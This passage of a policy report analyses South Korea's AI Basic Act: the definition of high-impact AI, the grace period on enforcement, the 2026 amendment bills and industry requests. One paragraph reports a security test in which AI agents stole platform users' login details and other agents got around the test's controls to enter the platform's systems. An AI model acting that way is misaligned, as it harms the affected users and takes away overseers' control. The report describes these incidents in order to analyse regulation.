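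Self-driving cars show how this can work. The act mentions only the main operations of vehicles and transport systems. In January 2026, Digital Today reported, the government's position was that the rules apply to vehicles at Level 4 or above, meaning cars that drive themselves. Carmakers can apply that threshold fairly easily, but the industry expected the scope to widen quickly, and officials can change the threshold without a vote.

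Eight months later companies were still confused, even with the guidelines. The ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026. About a quarter of these (117) were about whether an AI system was high-impact, according to Electronic Times' *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026). These enquiries show that the guidelines had not settled the point Choi raised in February 2025. They don't prove that the definition is defective, since any new law brings questions and the duty to label AI-generated content brought more (212).

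Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the same newspaper that people can disagree about what counts as a "significant impact" depending on their point of view. Because the phrase determines who has to comply, Seon wants the criteria in the act or a binding regulation rather than in a ministry notice. This is a good answer to the claim that a framework act should leave detail to others. Such an act can leave out how a hospital should document its risk management, but whether the hospital has that duty at all is more basic. A company that relies on a guideline also has less protection if the ministry changes its mind. A decree could satisfy Seon, however, so the argument supports Choi's complaint about uncertainty more than his wish to rewrite Article 2.

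### The view that the rules protect too little

Other critics think the rules are too weak. A comparison of hiring practices in a Korean human resources journal, *적소적재 채용 전략을 위한 AI 정책과 활용 동향 분석* (2025), found that South Korea had no rules specific to AI in hiring, no compulsory bias audits and no duty to disclose how a system evaluates applicants. The last point is slightly overstated, since Article 34 requires a way to explain the main criteria, but only "as far as technically possible", which is a broad exception when the tool is a large neural network.

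Asia Economy's *AI Penetrates the Job Market First* likewise found that the act offered few remedies. It cited an American lawsuit in which job applicants allege that algorithms made by Workday, a personnel software company, systematically excluded older people. An applicant in Seoul excluded in the same way by a ranking tool would get little help from Articles 33 to 35, which regulate the company's preparations and provide no compensation.

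This view is compatible with Choi's. An unclear test can also hurt applicants, because the employer or software maker applies it first and has a reason to conclude that its own product is not covered. A clearer definition could cover more AI or less. For example, An Se-jun reported that one of the 2026 amendment bills would expressly add work allocation and personnel management. Choi does not seem indifferent to redress, since he promised in his September 2026 column to write about how citizens can get real remedies when something goes wrong. But his documented objections to the high-impact rules are about predictability, which mainly benefits the companies that must comply.

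### What was still unclear in November 2026

By November 2026 lawyers were also asking whom the rules bind. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) covered a public seminar on 16 November where Kang Ji-won of Bae, Kim & Lee raised the question. The duties fall on businesses that "provide" AI or products and services that use it. A bank that builds its own loan-screening AI could argue that it provides loans and only uses the AI internally. If so, it would be neither a developer nor a user of AI as the act defines those terms, and might not even have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang did not accept this reading and wanted the law to rule it out.

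An employer that built its own ranking tool could try the same argument. Rhim, in *Understanding South Korea’s New AI Law*, says the act may cover employers whose AI materially influences workplace decisions. But Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, notes that internal use does not by itself make a company an AI business. His example is staff who summarise documents with a chatbot, which is a much easier case than hiring. The American technology trade group CCIA (2025) complained about the draft decree, saying that "AI business" was too broad and that the rules should separate developers from the companies that deploy their systems.

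Kang then listed uses whose status is unclear even to a company that knows the act applies to it. The act covers loan screening, but it is unclear whether setting insurance premiums or automated investing also counts as high-impact. It covers hiring, but other personnel decisions are open to interpretation. Kang wanted companies to be able to predict whether a use counts, not to classify all of these uses as high-impact.

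The manager's signature also remained a problem, because when an employee consults an AI score before deciding on a loan or an applicant, someone has to establish how much the score influenced the decision. Kang wanted clearer criteria for this.

Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the seminar that human oversight becomes even harder with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions for a user. A check at the end may come too late to prevent damage, while requiring approval at every step removes much of the benefit of using an agent. Jeong wanted to specify which actions need prior approval and to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident. Jeong also found the act's treatment of compensation inadequate, but wanted lawmakers to assess the social and economic effects of any new rule before adopting it. According to Kang, some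 companies were considering their own "medium-risk" category for services that could harm consumers but did not meet the legal definition of high-impact AI.

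## The dispute over delay and the law's first year, 2025 to 2026

The AI Basic Act gave companies about a year to prepare for their new duties. Many wanted longer, but their requests varied, and the Korean word 유예 (a deferral or grace period) can describe several of them.

### Who asked for which delay

The Assembly could postpone the regulatory articles by statute, so companies would have no duties under them until later. It could also phase in the articles, with some duties starting earlier than others. Or the science ministry could keep the start dates but delay enforcement. A company that ignored the articles would then be breaking the law but would face no penalty for a while.

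Park Sung-ho, chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, combined the first two ideas at the science committee's hearing on 25 February 2025. Asia Economy reported that he wanted support for industry to start on time and the regulatory provisions to follow in phases, with a grace period of two to three years. His reason was that South Korea would be the first country to put such a law fully into effect. By April he was describing his position as a three-year postponement, though he wanted to see the draft decree before judging the rules, according to Asia Economy's *K-Internet Chairman Calls for Postponement of AI Basic Act Regulations*.

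That month a group of lawmakers led by Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party proposed a bill to postpone Articles 31 to 35, which set the duties on transparency, very large models and high-impact AI, for three years, until January 2029. Hwang feared that the country would lose its chance to become an AI power if it regulated too early, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). The bill would not have delayed the domestic agent rule in Article 36 or the power to investigate in Article 40, though the ministry would have had little to investigate while the other duties were postponed.

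No record of a vote on Hwang's bill has come to light. The articles took effect on the original date, so the bill failed to delay them, whatever its formal status. Asia Economy's *Vice Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon* reported that by October 2025 Hwang was asking for less, namely three years without investigations or fines for ventures and start-ups only. The ministry could delay enforcement in this way without changing the act.

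No statement by Choi for or against postponement has turned up from 2025 or 2026. His criticism of the wording is consistent with either position. Someone who finds a definition unclear might want to postpone the duties until lawmakers fix it, or could want the law to start so that real cases show what needs fixing.

His closest remark came ten days before the act took effect, when he told Financial News that enforcement was the first step in "a phased process of amendment" and that public debate on revising the act should begin at the same time. "Phased" here describes how lawmakers should change the law, not how companies should start to comply with it. He took the starting date as given, though by then it could hardly have been changed.

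### What the government chose

Choonsik Yoo (2025) reported in *Grace period in South Korea AI law may only have limited impact* that in August 2025 the government was leaning towards suspending some or all of the law's duties and penalties for a few years. The plan then narrowed. In October Bae Kyung-hoon, by then science minister and deputy prime minister, told lawmakers he was considering a pause in investigations to ease the burden on start-ups. An updated draft decree in November provided for at least a year without fines, according to Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*.

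The duties took effect on 22 January 2026, but the ministry is holding back investigations, orders to correct violations, and fines during a grace period that will last until at least January 2027. Shin & Kim note an exception for very unusual cases, such as a death or a human rights violation that becomes a serious social issue.

The pause in investigations and orders probably matters more than the pause in fines. The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won for neglecting its duties on high-impact AI or failing to label AI-generated content, but only after the company disobeys an order. Without orders, the ministry cannot impose these fines, so for now these duties depend largely on companies' willingness to comply. The law firm Cooley also lists refusing an inspection as grounds for a fine, but this has little effect while inspections are mostly suspended.

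The ministry argued mainly that this arrangement would reduce confusion and give businesses time to prepare. The government also said that having the law in force would make regulation more predictable and help companies make business and investment decisions, according to Financial News.

Late enforcement has two further advantages over Hwang's original bill. The ministry can end a grace period without a vote, whereas the Assembly would have to pass another act to bring forward a postponed article. Companies also have a reason to ask questions now, and officials can use their enquiries to find faulty rules before fining anyone. The ministry's support desk would probably have received far fewer enquiries in 2026 if the main duties had been due in 2029.

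### Objections to the grace period

Choonsik Yoo reported that companies welcomed the grace period on fines but still worried about legal costs and wanted clearer rules and earlier guidance. The grace period does little to reduce those costs, because a company that intends to obey the law has to pay for advice whether or not the ministry is imposing fines, while a careless competitor can save the money.

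Start-ups were especially unprepared. In a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. The ministry was partly to blame, because it missed its own target of publishing a draft decree by the end of June and did not issue the final version until the day before the act took effect. Helen Lee points out that small firms face the same duties as large ones but lack legal and compliance teams.

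Civic groups object that the act's penalties are already weak and that the grace period removes even those. Kyoungsic Min criticizes the draft decree in an opinion piece titled *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Helen Lee gives the example of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photos of people into sexually explicit ones. The act would require such an image to be labeled and allow a fine if it wasn't, but it does not protect the person in the photo.

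Other laws partly fill this gap. Helen Lee also notes that a separate law on sexual violence provides for up to five years in prison for making sexually explicit deepfakes with intent to distribute them. The objection is harder to answer for harms that no specific criminal law covers, such as an unfair rejection by hiring software. The exception for human rights violations might allow an investigation, but only if the case became serious enough.

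Helen Lee prefers phased enforcement with higher penalties to a longer grace period. She cites the EU's AI Act, which set separate starting dates for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but does not say which Korean duties should come first. Labelling would be a reasonable candidate, since companies at least know whether their product generates images or text. Raising the fines for high-impact AI would be riskier while its definition is disputed. She seems to recognise this, since her first recommendation is to define high-impact AI properly.

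### The amendment bills of summer 2026

The amendments the Assembly had passed mostly promoted AI, including those on purchases by public bodies, which took effect in July, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). Lawmakers were meanwhile proposing changes to the duties the law imposes. They filed nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August, and by 7 August seven were before the science committee and two were open for public comment.

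An Se-jun describes eight of the nine. One would add children and teenagers to the vulnerable groups the act protects. The other seven are below.

| Sponsor | Proposed change | Effect on duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | Let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety | Heavier |
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | Make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to other systems | Heavier |
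| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Require public bodies to review security and control access before using AI | Heavier, for public bodies |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Treat AI that strongly influences work assignments and personnel management as high-impact | Heavier |
| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | State that developers may train AI on data other than personal data | Lighter |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling | Lighter |
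| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Divide labelling duties between AI developers and the companies that use their models | Redistributed |

The two largest parties do not split clearly into supporters and opponents of stricter rules. Democratic Party members wanted stricter rules for AI agents and looser rules for photo editing, which are compatible aims. None of the eight bills would postpone the existing duties, so the dispute had largely moved from when the rules should apply to what they should require. None would clarify "significant impact", the phrase Choi had criticised since early 2025, although Jeon's bill would add another area where companies must interpret it.

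Ahn's bill addresses a problem in the labelling rules. A company can mark AI-generated content visibly or invisibly, for example with metadata that only software can read. If it marks content invisibly, under the ministry's guideline it must also tell users at least once in text or speech. Critics told Electronic Times that this requirement makes invisible marking almost pointless. Ahn's bill would have developers add the machine-readable mark and service companies add a visible one. Each company would do the task it is best able to do, but a small service built on a foreign model would depend on the foreign developer for the machine-readable mark.

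These bills are a small part of the AI legislation proposed in the 22nd Assembly. By November, lawmakers had filed 477 AI-related bills, at more than four times the previous Assembly's monthly rate, Electronic Times reported.

### Choi's argument in September 2026

In a column of 8 September 2026, Choi argued that lawmakers should lay a minimum of groundwork before harm occurs, even though legislating ahead of technology can restrict innovation. Choi presented the AI Basic Act as part of that groundwork.

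This is close to what he told the science committee in 2024, when he wanted the law to set only the most basic principles and leave the rest to each field. The column gives a reason for having even a short law early, which the press reports of his testimony do not. It does not settle the hard question of what "minimum groundwork" includes, and almost everyone in the dispute could accept the phrase while disagreeing about that. Park Sung-ho would have started with support for industry, while civic groups would have included an independent supervisor.

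On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to pace the most advanced AI, which soon gave Choi occasion to be more specific. The heads of several rival companies sympathised, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were opposed or sceptical, as Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University recounts in *AI 속도조절의 필요성과 실현가능성* (2026).

The debate renewed Korean interest in the AI Basic Act. *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'* (Newsis, 2026) likens Amodei's proposal for safety checks at successive levels of capability to the act's extra duties for very large models. Those duties cover models that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect basic rights. The resemblance is limited because the Korean rule requires a company to assess its own risks and send the results to the ministry, whereas Amodei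 wanted outside evaluators to do this.

Choi answered Amodei on 20 September in *프런티어 AI 시대, 한국 답은 검증 가능한 가속* (2026). He rejected a general slowdown or halt and proposed "verifiable acceleration" (검증 가능한 가속), in which South Korea develops AI quickly while improving its ability to test, control and repair it. His warning about an uneven 유예 refers to a pause in AI development, so it isn't evidence of his view on postponing the act's duties.

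He had two main objections to a slowdown. He argued that being able to imagine a catastrophe does not justify restricting development, and that the evidence for such risks still comes largely from models, controlled experiments and theory. He also suspected that a pause would protect the leading companies, because they were unlikely to stop their internal research, and that new certification requirements could become trade barriers for countries trying to catch up.

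The first objection relies on a distinction between hypothetical disasters, which call for research and preparation, and proven harms such as fraud and cyberattacks, which call for immediate rules. Some recent incidents fit neither group well. Lee Seong-yeop describes an OpenAI security test in which AI agents stole the login details of users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other agents later got around the test's controls and entered the platform's systems. These were real intrusions and small examples of AI acting outside human control. Choi's practical advice, including faster patching, restricted access and better logs, would help against such incidents however they are classified.

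He had asked for a lean law, but his list of safeguards is long. Building on the current act, he wanted tests before release, independent red teams, outside verification and release in stages. After release, he wanted monitoring, reports of serious incidents, recalls and a system of redress. He did not say which of these should be legal duties and which good practice. But he wanted South Korea to be able to require foreign suppliers to share evaluation results and take part in joint testing as a condition of entering its market. Those suppliers could object that this is the kind of trade barrier he warned about.

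Choi's emphasis in the column differs from 2024. At the hearing, he asked for special exceptions that would let developers do more, with the stated aims of faster innovation and an AI ecosystem based on trust, according to Asia Economy. In the column, he also called for people affected by AI to have rights to an explanation, an objection and a remedy, which is much closer to what the civic campaigner Yoo Seung-ik had demanded at the hearing. Choi may have changed his mind as the technology advanced, or he may have been answering a different question. The two positions are compatible if sector laws or voluntary practice supply most of the safeguards, but harder to reconcile if he wants them all in the AI Basic Act.

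### The business federation's requests

On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries (한국경제인협회), which represents large companies, announced that it had sent the science ministry 19 requests for changes. Its first concern was AI that companies use only internally, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026). It wanted the rules to treat such systems, except high-impact AI, differently from commercial services, even when affiliates of one group share them. The decree already exempts purely internal uses from the notice and labelling rules, so the request matters mainly for the remaining duties and for shared systems.

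The federation also asked for a narrower definition of generative AI. The act's definition covers AI that imitates the structure and characteristics of its input data to produce results. The federation feared that this could include a system that only predicts a score or a probability, which would then need labels meant for artificial text and images. It also asked the ministry to state that certain research tools, such as those that predict a drug's toxicity before human trials, are not high-impact AI.

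Some of the federation's requests would add regulation. Developers currently need only make an effort to give information to the companies that use their AI, and the federation wanted to require them to provide it. It also thought that a company that turns a general office tool into high-impact AI should be responsible for managing the risks. Choi had argued in September that responsibility should follow actual information and control instead of formal business categories. These proposals apply much the same principle, though nothing suggests that the federation took the idea from him.

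In exchange, the federation wanted to end the requirement that companies publish how they meet their high-impact duties, arguing that much of the material is core technical information. This argument is weaker because the decree already lets companies leave out trade secrets. The change would help a bank that buys loan-screening software, but the bank's applicants would lose one of their few ways to learn how the system is supervised.

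The federation's simplest complaint was that two ministry notices were unfinished. The ministry had published a draft notice on high-impact AI duties in March and another on the safety of very large models in July, but had finalised neither by the end of October. By then, the grace period, which was meant to give companies time to prepare, had less than three months of its guaranteed year left.
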